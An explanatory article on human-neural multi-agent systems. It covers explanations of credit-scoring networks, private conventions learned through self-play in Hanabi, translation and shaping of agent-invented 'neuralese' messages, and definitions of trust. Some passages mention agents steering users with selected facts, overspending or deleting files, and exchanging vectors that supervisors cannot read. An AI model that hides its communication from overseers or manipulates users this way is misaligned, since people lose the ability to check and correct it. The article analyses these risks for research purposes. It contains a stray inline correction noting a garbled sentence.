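# Human-neural multi-agent systems: trust, unintelligible outputs and the quality of explanations

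## Humans and neural agents working toward one goal

A human-neural multi-agent system is one in which people and neural agents interact and communicate to reach a common goal. A neural agent is a program or robot that uses a trained neural network to make its decisions. A loan officer who reads a network's credit assessment before deciding on an application is part of such a system. So is someone who plays a cooperative video game with a computer-controlled partner or has a language-model assistant arrange her week. Francesco Leofante and Alessio Lomuscio of Imperial College London introduced the name in *Towards Robust Contrastive Explanations for Human-Neural Multi-Agent Systems* (2023), a three-page conference abstract, and published a longer version the same year as *Robust explanations for human-neural multi-agent systems with formal verification*. They started from the problem that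 people normally cannot make sense of a neural agent's outputs, which makes it harder to build systems people can trust. They did not measure the effect on trust, and the abstract mentions user studies only as future work.

Leofante and Lomuscio's definition requires at least one person, at least one neural agent, a shared goal, and a channel through which actions or messages pass between them. The shared goal is the difficult requirement. A loan officer and a credit-scoring network can share the goal of lending to people who will repay, but the applicant wants the loan either way. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026) allow for this in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, where they write that the participants' objectives may coincide, partly overlap or conflict. Leofante and Lomuscio's main case study concerns advice to applicants, so it fits their definition only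 if one describes the common goal rather loosely.

### How a neural agent acts and learns

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Its input is a list of numbers, such as the income and existing debt on a loan application. Each unit in the network's first layer multiplies those numbers by its weights, adds up the products, and passes the sum through a simple fixed function (a common one replaces negative values with zero). The next layer does the same with the first layer's results, and so on until the last layer gives the output. The weights start out random and training adjusts them, so nobody writes down the rule that turns an application into a decision. During training, a program runs the network on examples, measures how far each output is from the desired one, works out which small change to each weight would reduce the error, and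 makes that change. It repeats this many thousands of times.

When the output is an action, the rule that leads from observation to action is the agent's policy. Researchers write it $\pi_\theta(a \mid o)$: the probability that the agent takes action $a$ after observing $o$, given weights $\theta$. A credit-scoring network can learn from past cases with known outcomes. A cook in a video game has no such answer key, since nobody can say what the right move was at each instant, so designers use a reward instead, a number that the game issues after each step (some points for a delivered soup, say, and otherwise nothing). Training by reward, or reinforcement learning, adjusts $\theta$ to raise the expected total

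$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big]$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for somewhat less. In effect, moves that tend to precede more reward than usual become more probable.

In each pass through the loop, the agent receives an observation of where both cooks stand, what is in the pots and which orders are open. The network turns this into a probability for each possible move, and the program samples one move from these probabilities, perhaps a step toward the onions. The person sees the step and goes for a plate instead. If the game has a message channel, either partner may also announce a plan. The kitchen then changes with their moves, and when they serve a soup, both receive the same points. In training, the network's weights then change slightly and the loop repeats. When the agent later plays with a real person,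 its weights usually stay fixed, so the person has to do most of the adapting.

Neural agents can learn to communicate while they learn to act. In *Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation*, Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus (2016) let several agents exchange continuous numbers rather than words, and trained this communication alongside the policy. The agents outperformed versions that could not communicate, but the researchers could interpret the resulting language only in some cases. The team included no people, and a channel that works well between networks may be useless to a human partner.

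In the kitchen, the scoring rule fixes the shared goal in advance, but in other settings often only the person knows the goal. Mirsky and colleagues point to a formal model of that situation, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which person and agent pursue the same reward but the agent starts without knowing what it is. The agent must infer the reward from what the person does and says, so teaching, asking and demonstrating become actions within the joint problem, each with a downside and a possible benefit.

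### Adviser, co-actor, delegate

What a person needs to know about a neural agent depends a good deal on the job the agent has.

An adviser produces a recommendation and a person decides. Leofante and Lomuscio trained a credit-scoring agent on real application data from a competition by the credit-scoring company FICO; put a loan officer in front of it and the arrangement is complete. The officer could do the whole task without the network, so her problem is when to depart from its output. For that she needs to know how often the network errs on applications like this one, and which entries in the application made the difference, because she may hold facts that the data lack. The applicant needs something else, namely what to change. In an interview with SAIL (2023), his former research group at Imperial, Leofante describes an applicant who learns that a salary higher by 10,000 would get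 the loan approved. The applicant manages 12,000, reasonably assuming that more is better, and the network may reject the application again, because the boundary between its "yes" and "no" regions need not follow that assumption. (Leofante and Lomuscio's algorithms search for advice with a proven margin for such deviations.)

A co-actor works in the same environment as the person, at the same time. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) describes an Overcooked experiment in which a person and an artificial cook can each do only some of the steps in preparing an order, such as chopping or frying, so neither can deliver food alone. An average accuracy figure helps the person very little here. She needs to predict the agent's next move soon enough to plan her own, including which task it will pick up, what it will do when she blocks its way, and whether its behaviour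 changes at all in response to hers. A written reason that takes ten seconds to read would probably come too late for her to use.

A delegate acts for its user, often while she is doing something else. *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) discusses language-model agents that can browse the web, run code and make purchases. Such an agent can spend money in ways its user never intended, leak her card number, or overwrite family photos. In the paper's programming example, an agent that repairs a bug may miss the requirement that older software must keep working, update the program but not its tests, open a security hole, or remove an unrelated function, and each of these needs a separate check. The user therefore needs to know beforehand what the agent can and cannot do, during the task what it is about to do (especially if she cannot undo it), and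 afterwards what it did. She also needs a way to check that the agent has understood her goal. A good track record is weaker evidence here than with a credit-scoring network, because the same request can lead to a different sequence of actions on another day.

The roles describe how people and the software divide authority over a decision. Mirsky and colleagues note that the level of authority can vary separately for gathering information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. If a bank starts sending rejections automatically whenever the score falls below some threshold, its adviser becomes a delegate, even though the model's weights are unchanged.

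### Teammate or tool

"Human-agent system" is the broader of two older terms that cover much of the same ground. *Explainability in Human-Agent Systems* (Rosenfeld and Richardson, 2019) uses it for systems where people and agents work together, including tutoring programs, recommendation systems, service robots and self-driving cars. The agents don't have to be neural networks. The paper defines a decision model as transparent when the user can readily understand it and the explanation matches how the decision is actually made. A small decision tree meets this definition, but a deep neural network does not. People working with neural agents therefore can't use the easiest remedy, which is to read the rule behind a decision, and need a separate tool to explain it.

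A "human-AI team" has to meet more social requirements than a human-neural multi-agent system, which needs only a common goal and some interaction. The fullest definition of such a team that Hughes and Habli quote requires partners to act as team members, have unique and complementary capabilities, adapt their roles, share their intents, and develop shared mental models and trust.

*From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) traces the argument over whether any AI system should be called a "teammate" to the 1960s. J.C.R. Licklider envisioned a partnership between man and computer, while Douglas Engelbart saw computers as extensions that people control. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist, now defends Engelbart's view and wants "supertools" instead of teammates. Hughes and Habli took a more empirical approach, examining what researchers have people and machines do in work on human-AI teams.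 They sorted 54 studies from 53 papers by who depends on whom, whether the roles are interchangeable, who leads and how communication flows. Five arrangements appeared at least three times each.

| Arrangement in Hughes and Habli | Studies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One AI assists one person, who makes the final decision | 18 | Classifying images after seeing the AI's suggestion |
| Three or more members with different jobs | 11 | Two people fly and photograph, an AI navigates |
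| A pair with different jobs who need each other to finish | 6 | Preparing orders in Overcooked |
| A pair with the same job | 4 | Scoring goals in the video game Rocket League |
| A larger group with the same job | 3 | Agreeing on quiz answers |

If a team requires an AI that people see as a teammate and that has capabilities of its own, 25 studies (46%) are excluded. The assistants are excluded because they are only tools, and both same-job arrangements are excluded because they lack distinct roles. Hughes and Habli conclude that findings from one arrangement may not apply to another. For example, a lesson about sharing the lead in Rocket League is of little use to someone who has sole charge of an image classifier.

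The 46% figure is less reliable than it looks, because the first author did the coding alone and the search covered only papers with the phrase "human-AI team" in the title or keywords. More importantly, Hughes and Habli concede that their categories cannot separate a tool from a teammate, so their exclusion of the assistants rests on their own judgement rather than on the data. They remark that, with some generosity, one could find interdependence between a person and a calculator. The warning about transfer seems sound whichever side the reader takes, since it depends only on the differences in the table.

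(Correction: the last sentence above came out garbled. It should read: "The warning about transfer holds up without that judgement, since it depends only on the differences in the table.")

According to *Tool or Team-Mate?*, a news item from the German research centre RC Trust, a 2026 conference paper by ten researchers tries to resolve the dispute by separating three questions: what a system does, how people experience it and what responsibilities it should have. The answers need not agree. The paper is conceptual and offers no new experiments, but *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, a field study by Qadri, Denton and colleagues (2026), describes a case in which the answers differ. For five months, more than 20 teams at a large technology company worked with an agent that had its own account, filed bugs and scheduled meetings unprompted. It functioned much like a colleague, yet the 17 users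 interviewed, from 11 teams, had no ready idea of what it was and felt it should earn its autonomy step by step. The agent's developers co-wrote the study, though separate researchers ran the interviews and the analysis. The study did not assess whether the teams worked better.

### What researchers consider unsolved

Mirsky and colleagues wrote their report for the community around AAMAS, a conference on autonomous agents and multi-agent systems. In their running example, a user delegates the organisation of a busy week to a language-model assistant with access to her calendar and email. They argue that fluent conversation does not establish that the user and the assistant understand the task in the same way.

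The assistant has to tell a user's lasting preferences from temporary constraints. Language models succeed on some tests of reasoning about other people's beliefs, but the results depend on the task's wording. Mirsky and colleagues suggest pairing the model with an explicit record of what the user seems to believe and want, with the evidence for each entry, so that people can inspect and revise that record.

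Another difficulty is deciding what an agent may do without approval. An assistant might be allowed to move a routine appointment but not to cancel an important meeting. An assistant that asks about everything is of little use, and approval requests don't protect anyone if the user lacks the time or context to judge them. Older research on adjustable autonomy offers rules that weigh the quality of a decision against delay and disruption to the user. For current agents, these rules would also have to cover permissions and irreversible actions.

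People may disagree with the assistant and with each other. Disputes about facts call for inquiry, while conflicting interests may call for negotiation. A majority vote among models is not a proper way to settle either. Mirsky and colleagues favour formal argumentation, in which explicit rules determine which claims defeat others. A user can then challenge a premise and see whether the conclusion changes. The guarantees of this method hold only if the language model extracted the arguments correctly.

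An agent can also sound confident and warm without being competent, and it can steer a user with selected true facts as well as with a lie. The report's goal is therefore appropriate reliance rather than maximum acceptance. Users should follow the agent when it is right and not when it is wrong. Both sides should also learn from working together. If an assistant organises a user's week well, that does not show that she understands the assistant better or could still plan a week herself.

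These remedies are research directions proposed by the community that developed most of the methods. Mirsky and colleagues themselves warn that guarantees proven for a formal model can fail when an agent misreads language or a tool has an unexpected effect.

### From an output to a joint result

An explanation can improve what a person and an agent achieve together only through several steps. In the loan officer's case, the network outputs a rejection. A separate procedure computes an explanation, for instance that a somewhat higher income would have led to approval. The officer then believes that income mattered to the network's output, and she also knows that the applicant starts a better-paid job next month. Her belief affects her reliance, that is, whether she acts on the rejection, which an observer can record regardless of how she feels about the network. Over many applications, her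 decisions add up to a joint result, which may or may not be better than what she or the network would have achieved alone.

Any step can fail even when the others succeed. The explanation may misreport what determined the output; Mirsky and colleagues note that a fluent rationale can raise acceptance of a recommendation without identifying its real basis. The officer may misread an accurate explanation, or understand it and follow the network anyway because she has forty more files to review. Even if she relies on the network exactly as much as her evidence warrants, she gains little if she and the network make errors on the same applications.

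## Why a neural agent's actions and messages are hard to read

The loan officer needs a separate explanation procedure because she can't read the network's reasons off its computation, which is arithmetic on a very large number of weights. Agents that act alongside people or exchange messages can be hard to read in two further ways. An agent trained only with copies of itself may follow conventions that an outsider cannot guess, and an agent that learned its messages from scratch may use signals with no human meaning. These problems can occur separately, and a remedy for one may not help with the others.

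### The weights do not state a rule

*The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) compared hand-written programs with neural agents at Hanabi, a cooperative card game. One of the programs, FireFlower, contains the rule that a hint generally marks a card to play, newer cards first. Anyone who reads that rule has a good idea of why FireFlower gave a particular hint. One of the neural agents, Rainbow, is tiny by current standards, but it has 512 × 512 = 262,144 weights just between its two hidden layers of 512 units each. A move depends on a great many of these weights at once, and no single weight represents a rule like "newer cards first".

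Bard and colleagues tried to find out what their neural agents were doing by counting which moves tended to follow which. After a colour hint from one agent, for example, its partner discarded its own fourth card roughly 40% of the time, compared with about 10% over all moves. A human partner can learn a regularity from such a count, but not why the agent gave a particular hint on a particular turn. People often can't predict an agent's next move by watching it, either. Karten, Tucker and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretable Learned Emergent Communication for Human-Agent Teams*, cite two earlier experiments, one with Ms. Pac-Man and one with a drastically simplified strategy game, in which observers predicted a neural agent's next action no better than chance, even with graphics that displayed some of the factors behind each action.

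### How self-play produces private conventions

In Hanabi, each player sees everyone's cards except her own. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, ranked 1 to 5, and the group tries to build one stack per colour in ascending order. Each card on a stack earns a point, so the maximum score is 25. On her turn, a player can play a card, discard one, or use one of eight shared tokens to give a hint, which points out all the cards of one colour or one rank in another player's hand ("your first and third cards are red"). Discarding recovers a token. If a player plays a wrong card, the group loses one of its three lives, and the game ends when it has none left.

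The group can give at most 29 hints in a game, too few to tell everyone both the colour and the rank of the 25 cards they need to play. Good players therefore infer more from a hint than it literally says. If Ann points to Ben's only red card early in the game, Ben can consider why she chose that hint, conclude that the card must be playable, and play it without knowing its rank.

Experienced players go further with a move called the finesse. Ann gives Cem a hint that will lead him to play a red 2, although the red 1 is not on the table. Ben, who plays before Cem, sees the coming mistake and wonders why Ann would cause it. The only sensible explanation is that Ben holds the red 1, probably as his newest card, and should play it now. Cem can then play the red 2, so one hint gets both cards onto the table. The reasoning is intricate, but a newcomer who assumes that Ann is trying to help could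 reconstruct it.

An agent trained by self-play has no need for hints that a newcomer could reconstruct. Write $V(\pi_i, \pi_j)$ for the average score when an agent with policy $\pi_i$ plays with one that has policy $\pi_j$. Self-play adjusts the weights to raise

$$V(\pi, \pi),$$

the score with an exact copy. Suppose that under code A a colour hint means "discard your fourth card", while under code B the colour tells the partner which card to play. Either code may score well as long as both players use it. Which one an agent ends up with depends on its random starting weights and on accidents early in training. The score of a mixed pair, $V(\pi_A, \pi_B)$, never enters the calculation. The two codes are real, incidentally: Bard and colleagues found them in two agents from separate runs of the same training method, called ACHA, which had reached similar scores.

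Once agents have settled on a code, it is hard for them to change it. The value of a hint depends on how the partner will interpret it, which depends on all the other situations in which the agent gives the same hint. Trying a single new hint therefore usually looks like a mistake, even if it belongs to a better code.

Bard and colleagues took the ten best two-player ACHA agents and the best Rainbow agent and had every pair play 1,000 games. Every agent scored 20 points or more when paired with a copy of itself. Scores were far lower when different agents played together, and some agents scored almost nothing with any partner but their own copy. Part of the drop comes from the scoring, since a team that lost all three lives got zero, however many cards it had already played. No person took part in these games, but a person who joins such an agent is in much the same position as the mismatched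 partner.

Self-play has succeeded in chess, Go and poker, which are two-player contests where one side's gain is the other's loss. In such games, an equilibrium strategy (one that neither side could improve on by changing its own play alone) guarantees a minimum result against any opponent, including one that follows a different equilibrium. Cooperative games offer no such guarantee, because how good a policy is depends on what the partner does.

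Separate self-play runs of Rainbow converged on nearly the same strategy, in which a rank hint typically means that the partner's newest card is playable. Bard and colleagues speculate that Rainbow's very short memory limited the number of possible strategies. Hand-written programs can also be hard to read. HatBot works out a recommended move for every other player, adds up the corresponding numbers, and encodes the remainder after division in its choice of hint. Anyone can inspect its rules, but a player who hadn't studied them wouldn't understand its hints. When the researchers paired SmartBot, another hand-written program, with ACHA agents, it crashed every time because its partner made moves that SmartBot's author had assumed would never occur.

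### Training for unfamiliar partners

Several training methods are meant to prevent private codes. Other-Play discourages agents from relying on arbitrary choices between equivalent signals, such as one colour rather than another. Any-Play adds a reward that exposes the agent to more varied play. Off-belief learning starts with an agent that uses only the literal content of hints and the state of the game, and infers no intention from its partner's moves. A level-2 agent then learns to play with that agent, a level-3 agent learns to play with the level-2 agent, and so on. The resulting conventions develop from literal meanings, so separate training runs should arrive at similar ones.

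*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) measured how well such agents play with different artificial partners. Each pair played 125 games. The Other-Play and Any-Play agents in the table were also trained to predict which of their cards were playable.

| Agent (average score of 25, from Siu and colleagues) | With its own copy | With a separately trained agent of the same kind | With agents of other kinds |
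|---|---|---|---|
| Other-Play | 23.9 | 23.0 | 16.4 |
| Any-Play | 23.1 | 22.0 | 16.1 |
| Off-belief, level 1 | 21.3 | 21.2 | 12.5 |
| Off-belief, level 4 | 24.2 | 23.9 | 13.5 |
| SmartBot (hand-written) | 23.3 | – | 10.4 |

The gap that made Bard and colleagues' mixed pairs fail has almost closed between agents from separate runs of the same method, but it is still wide between agents from different methods. The scores in the last column depend on which agents are in the pool, and this pool included one that moves at random, so no agent could have come close to 25. Siu and colleagues' rules also let a team that runs out of lives keep its points, so these scores can't be compared directly with the earlier near-zero ones.

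*Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) reports that the best hand-written Hanabi agent at the time averaged 15 points with human partners, while pairs of people on a popular online site averaged 17. Agents trained partly on records of human games may do better. Siu and colleagues mention one from 2022, piKL3, which reportedly had some of the best results with people. Its developers never released it, so nobody could include it in the comparison.

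### What people think of these partners

In 2021, several of the same researchers published an experiment comparing learned and hand-written agents as partners for people. Siu and colleagues reported that a better team score did not by itself make people like an agent more, and that people reacted strongly to moves that seemed irrational. People rated Other-Play poorly despite its high scores with artificial partners. The experiment left open whether people would ever prefer a learned partner to a hand-written one.

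The 2025 study was much broader, with 241 participants and eight agents. The participants, most of them from a subject pool at MIT, each played four two-player games with one agent and four with another, without knowing which agents they had. The agents were SmartBot, a second hand-written program called HolmesBot, Other-Play, Any-Play, three levels of off-belief agent, and the agent that moves at random. The researchers ignored the first game with each agent. Participants earned a dollar for every point of their average score. After each set of games they rated the agent on several statements, and the researchers added up six of the answers to get a teamwork rating out of 35.

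The off-belief agents received some of the highest ratings, ahead of the hand-written programs, which answers the question the 2021 experiment left open. Other-Play was about level with SmartBot. Other-Play and Any-Play both did poorly with people, although they had the best scores with unfamiliar artificial partners. When the researchers left out the random agent, the score with other kinds of artificial agent had almost no correlation with the teamwork rating (0.05, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one), which is worrying for developers who use that score as a stand-in for human partners.

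Siu and colleagues also report that a team's actual score with a human predicted the rating less well than some measures taken without any people, though the evidence for this is thinner. With the random agent excluded, the human-AI score had a correlation of 0.20 with the rating, compared with 0.17 for an agent's score with a copy of itself and 0.23 for its score with a separately trained agent of the same kind. The 0.23 figure also leaves out all the hand-written programs. Measures of how varied an agent's moves are, and of how closely they depend on the partner's last move, did somewhat better, at around 0.3, but they describe agents rather than games, and there were only seven agents. With the random agent included, the correlation was 0.45 for the score with a copy and 0.35 for the human-AI score.

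Participants objected to moves that looked plainly wrong. They could press a button whenever a partner's last move seemed questionable, and 43% of the presses that followed an agent's playing a card concerned a card that the agent already had enough information to recognise as unplayable. Discarding a card known to be playable was also associated with lower ratings. Siu and colleagues estimated a drop of nine points for each additional percentage point of such discards, but apart from the random agent, no agent made them in more than about 0.5% of its moves, so the nine-point figure is an extrapolation. Some of these moves may have been sound over a longer horizon, but a human partner would see only an apparent mistake.

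It's plausible that the off-belief agents owe their ratings to being more intelligible, since their hints stay closer to literal meanings, but the experiment can't settle this. Two of the six statements in the rating were "I understand the bot's intentions" and "The bot is predictable", but the others covered trust, good teamwork, the expected result of a future game, and whether the bot understood the participant. The study also didn't ask participants to predict what the agent would do next, and people can feel they understand an agent without being able to do that. Although the study dates from 2025, the training methods in it date from 2019 to 2022.

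*Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues, 2026) presents two questionnaires for people who work with an AI partner. The first measures how cooperative the partner seems within a single task, based on qualities such as making its intentions visible, being predictable and responding to direction. The second measures whether people come to feel that they are part of a team. In three studies with 409 participants in total, one each with a cooperative card game, a language model and a decision-support system, the questionnaires distinguished partners of differing cooperative quality. Both questionnaires measure people's impressions of a partner, so someone could find an agent predictable and still predict it badly.

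### Messages that agents invent

The rules of Hanabi guarantee that a hint has a literal meaning, even if an agent's private code adds another. Messages that agents learn for themselves, as in Sukhbaatar and colleagues' system, have no literal meaning.

*Translating Neuralese* (Andreas, Dragan and Klein, 2017) describes a driving game in which two agents must each get a car through an intersection without seeing the other. At every step, each agent receives its own observation and the other's last message, then outputs an action and a new message, which is a list of 64 numbers. Training rewards both agents for arriving without a collision and adjusts their messages along with their driving. The agents might end up sending their coordinates at every step, or announcing only when they enter and leave the intersection. Either code would work, and both would look like streams of decimals to an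 observer. Andreas and colleagues call such a code "neuralese".

An observer who reads a single message correctly may still learn little from it. Karten and colleagues trained up to ten cars to cross a junction blind, then examined their messages. The cars sent the same signal whether they were about to move or to brake. They tended to signal their presence when they entered and afterwards relied on what the others had remembered. At least 30% of the messages carried no information. An observer who knew that a signal meant "there is a car in this lane" still wouldn't know what the car was going to do.

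### Translating a message by the belief it induces

Ordinary machine translation learns from texts that exist in both languages. No such texts exist for neuralese and English, so Andreas and colleagues instead treat two messages as having the same meaning if they lead a listener to the same belief about the speaker's situation.

Let $x_a$ be what the speaker observes, $x_b$ what the listener observes, and $z$ the message. The belief that $z$ induces is the probability of each possible speaker situation, given the message and what the listener can see:

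$$\beta(z, x_b) = p(x_a \mid z, x_b)$$

Bayes' rule yields this belief from how often speakers send $z$ in each situation. For neuralese, that frequency comes from the trained agent, and for English it comes from a model fitted to records of people playing the same game. The mismatch between a learned message $z_r$ and a human phrase $z_h$ is then

$$q(z_r, z_h) = \mathbb{E}\big[D_{KL}\big(\beta(z_r, X_b)\,\|\,\beta(z_h, X_b)\big) \mid z_r, z_h\big]$$

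where $D_{KL}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero for identical beliefs and grows as they come apart. The expectation averages over the situations in which the two messages might occur. The translation of $z_r$ is the phrase with the smallest $q$.

An example with made-up numbers shows why frequency alone would be a bad guide. Suppose the other car is equally likely to be approaching the junction, inside it, or past it, and nothing the listener sees favours any of these. The table gives the chance that a speaker sends each message in each situation.

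| Other car is | Agent sends vector *m* | Person says "crossing now" | Person says "ok" |
|---|---|---|---|
| approaching | 10% | 4% | 60% |
| in the junction | 80% | 28% | 60% |
| past it | 10% | 8% | 60% |

A listener who receives *m* should believe that the three situations have probabilities of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. "Crossing now" leads to 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, while "ok" leaves them at a third each. The divergence of *m* from "crossing now" is

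$$0.1\ln\tfrac{0.1}{0.1} + 0.8\ln\tfrac{0.8}{0.7} + 0.1\ln\tfrac{0.1}{0.2} \approx 0.04,$$

and the same sum for "ok" comes to 0.46, so the method chooses "crossing now". A translator that picked whatever people most often say when the agent sends *m* would choose "ok", which has a 60% chance of coming up in those situations against about 24% for "crossing now". It would be the more typical remark and tell the listener nothing.

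Andreas and colleagues also proved a bound for a simplified game with one message and one action. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the mismatch is at most $D$, and the listener chooses the best action given its belief, then translation lowers expected reward by at most $\sqrt{2D}$. In the example, the bound is about 0.27 for "crossing now" and 0.96 for "ok". It therefore rules out a severe loss for a good translation, but it becomes tight only when the match is nearly perfect.

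Andreas and colleagues' translation method aims to give the listener true beliefs, which can conflict with getting the best joint result. In their example, one language has a name for each of three shapes, while another distinguishes only "few" sides from "many". The listener must pull a lever according to the shape's size. "Many" is the closest translation of "hexagon", but only the false "few" makes the listener pull the right lever. A translator built only to improve teamwork would therefore mislead the listener. They chose accuracy because they wanted people to understand the agent as well as work with it.

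Translating by matching beliefs beat both random translation and translation by frequency in two guessing games, one about colours and one about photographs of birds. For colours, a listener even did slightly better with translated neuralese than with the human descriptions. The driving game was much harder. A listener had to decide which of two situations a message came from, and got 57% right with translated neuralese, compared with 77% with human messages and 50% expected from guessing. When a recorded human driver "spoke" to an agent through the translator, pairs completed 67% of games, no more than with the frequency-based translation and only slightly more than the 64% with random messages. The listener in the guessing tests was usually a simulated human, which agreed with real people's judgements 77% to 83% of the time depending on the game. Translation seems to work when a message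 names something people have words for, and people apparently lack words for much of what a learned driving code contains.

### Constraining what agents can learn to send

The alternative is to shape the code during training. Tucker, Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-Agent Communication via the Information Bottleneck Principle*, start from a theory about human languages, namely that they compress meanings efficiently, keeping words informative without requiring too many distinctions. Their agents maximise

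$$\lambda_U\, U(X,Y) \;-\; \lambda_I\, \mathbb{E}\big[d(X,\hat X)\big] \;-\; \lambda_C\, I(X,C)$$

$U$ is success at the task. $d(X,\hat X)$ is the error when a listener tries to reconstruct the speaker's input $X$ from the message alone, so a small error means an informative message. The mutual information $I(X,C)$ between inputs and signals $C$ measures complexity as the number of bits the signals carry about the input. The three weights $\lambda$ set how much each term counts.

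For instance, a speaker directing a listener to one of nine equally likely landmarks might use nine signals, which carry $\log_2 9 \approx 3.2$ bits. With three signals, each covering three landmarks, the complexity halves to about 1.6 bits, but the listener has to guess among the three. A high $\lambda_C$ pushes the agents toward the smaller vocabulary, and a high $\lambda_I$ toward the larger one. If only $U$ counts, the agents can settle on any code that solves the task.

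Tucker and colleagues implemented this with a speaker network that produces a point in a continuous space, with some random variation, and then replaces it with the nearest of a limited set of learned vectors. The listener receives one of a fixed number of "words", but these still have positions relative to each other in the space. In the landmark game, more weight on informativeness made the agents learn faster, while a stronger penalty on complexity led to simpler codes and lower rewards.

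In a second game the speaker had to tell the listener which of two colours was the target. As the penalty on complexity rose, colour words merged, for example "yellow" with "orange". The further apart two colours looked, the further apart their signals tended to be (the two distances correlated with an $r^2$ of 0.97). The researchers compared the agents' codes with records of colour naming in 110 human languages and found that they had to vary the complexity penalty to get codes resembling each language. A vocabulary that divides colours roughly as some human language does may be easier for people to learn, but this remains untested because no people used the codes.

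Karten and colleagues, one of whom co-wrote that work, did test learned codes on people. Their agents also chose from a limited set of learned vectors, called prototypes, but training constrained how often they sent messages and had no term for informativeness. It maximised $R_{env} - \lambda R_{comm}$, the task reward minus a penalty designed to hold communication to a chosen budget. On the junction task, agents with a 30% budget sent 26% of the possible messages and succeeded in 93% of runs, compared with 96% for agents with no limit.

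In the first experiment with people, a parent searches a grid for a lost child, who sends one token to indicate its location. The agents had settled on nine prototypes, each for a patch of the grid, and neighbouring prototypes tended to stand for neighbouring patches. Of 106 recruits, 76 remained after exclusions. Half of the participants used the prototypes, and the others used unrelated symbols in the same arrangement on the screen, but with shuffled meanings. Everyone played 20 rounds in each role, with an agent in the other, and had to work out the meanings by trial and error.

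Teams with prototypes needed 12.7 steps on average to find the child, against 13.6 with unrelated symbols. The advantage seems to come entirely from the rounds in which the person was the child and chose the token (13.1 steps against 14.5). The difference was not significant when the person was the parent and had to interpret the agent's token, and only those rounds test whether people can read what an agent sends. Karten and colleagues suggest that a human parent keeps exploring after a confusing message, whereas the agent does not, which would hide some of the benefit. They may be right, but the result is still stronger evidence that people can learn to write the code than that they can learn to read it.

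Their second experiment tested how much agents should communicate. Each participant drove one car through the junction among five to nine cars driven by agents. After exclusions, there were 126 participants, divided into three groups.

| Messages from the other cars (Karten and colleagues) | Trials without a collision | Average reaction time |
|---|---|---|
| At every step | 74.6% | 1.12 s |
| Budget of 50% | 80.1% | 0.98 s |
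| Budget of 30% | 79.1% | 1.16 s |

Fewer messages helped, and the middle setting also gave the quickest reactions, which the researchers take as a sign of lower mental load. The difference in success was modest, and its significance test ($p = 0.026$) treats about 2,400 trials as independent although each participant contributed around 20. Participants saw the messages only after a program had decoded them into warning triangles showing where another car might be. The experiment therefore supports sending people less, but it did not test whether they could understand the messages undecoded.

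### Passing vectors instead of text

Agents built on language models usually write to each other in words, so a person can read the exchange, though the words may not give the model's real reasons. But agents don't have to use words. For each fragment of text, the model computes a vector, typically of thousands of numbers, and a final layer turns it into a probability for every fragment in the vocabulary. The program picks one, and only that fragment reaches the other agent. With a vocabulary of 100,000 fragments, the choice conveys at most about 17 bits. If developers pass on the vector instead, the receiving model can get much more of what the sender computed, and the sender saves the time it takes to write.

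The person supervising the agents then has to interpret neuralese again, but the agents may now be handling her calendar or money rather than a toy car. Andreas and colleagues suggested that their method could extend to any pair of networks in which one encodes an input and the other decodes it. However, the method needs a list of the situations the speaker might be in, the probability of each, and a record of what people say in them. A driving game provides all of this, but nobody could write such a list for organising a busy week. Restricting the agents to a small learned vocabulary would make their messages easier to study, but would lose much of the extra information that made vectors attractive to the developers.

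## What trust requires and whether it requires understanding

People rely on medicines and aeroplanes they don't understand, so a person who can't read an agent's weights or messages might reasonably rely on the agent too. Whether unreadable outputs should stop anyone from deploying a neural agent depends on what trust requires, and researchers don't all define trust the same way.

### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

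In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) defined trust as the willingness to be vulnerable to someone else's actions, in the expectation that they will do something that matters to you, whether or not you can monitor them. They were writing about colleagues and managers, and they distinguished trust from predictability and cooperation. A boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news is predictable, but nobody would risk bringing him any. An employee may cooperate with a colleague he distrusts because he knows that a powerful manager would punish the colleague for cheating him.

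In their model, trust in a particular party depends on its perceived ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability carries over easily to a credit-scoring network, but it is much less clear what it would mean for a network to wish an applicant well or hold to principles. Durán describes a dispute among philosophers over whether trusting an AI system requires some "extra factor" beyond reliability, and some of them resist the idea that people can or should trust such systems at all.

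Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, reviewed research on autopilots, industrial controllers and similar machines, and defined trust as an attitude, namely the expectation that an agent will help a person achieve her goals when she is uncertain and has something to lose. *Trust Us* compares this definition with trust as willingness to depend on the agent, and connects the two through risk. A person weighs her attitude toward the agent against the risk she perceives, and this determines how willing she is to depend on it. A loan officer whose attitude toward the network stays the same may be willing to follow it on a small loan but not on a large mortgage. Willingness is the more useful notion for decisions about deployment because it already takes the stakes into account.

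Reliance is behaviour, and Lee and See warn against inferring trust from it. An operator may trust an automatic controller but not use it because she doesn't have time to switch it on. An officer with forty files left to review may follow a neural network she doesn't trust. Workload and confidence in one's own judgement also affect reliance, so a log of how often people accepted an agent's output is weak evidence of how much they trusted it.

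Trustworthiness, unlike trust, is a property of the agent. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi et al., 2021) defines it relative to a "contract", meaning any stated expectation about what the agent will do. A credit-scoring network might keep a contract to predict defaults correctly but break one not to discriminate by race, so whether it is trustworthy depends on which contract we mean. Jacovi and colleagues also hold that trust requires perceived risk. If they are right, an experiment doesn't measure trust when it asks people how much they trust an agent on a task where mistakes do no harm.

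### When trust is warranted

Jacovi and colleagues consider trust warranted if the agent's trustworthiness causes it. They test this by asking whether the person's trust would change if someone changed the agent's ability to keep the contract.

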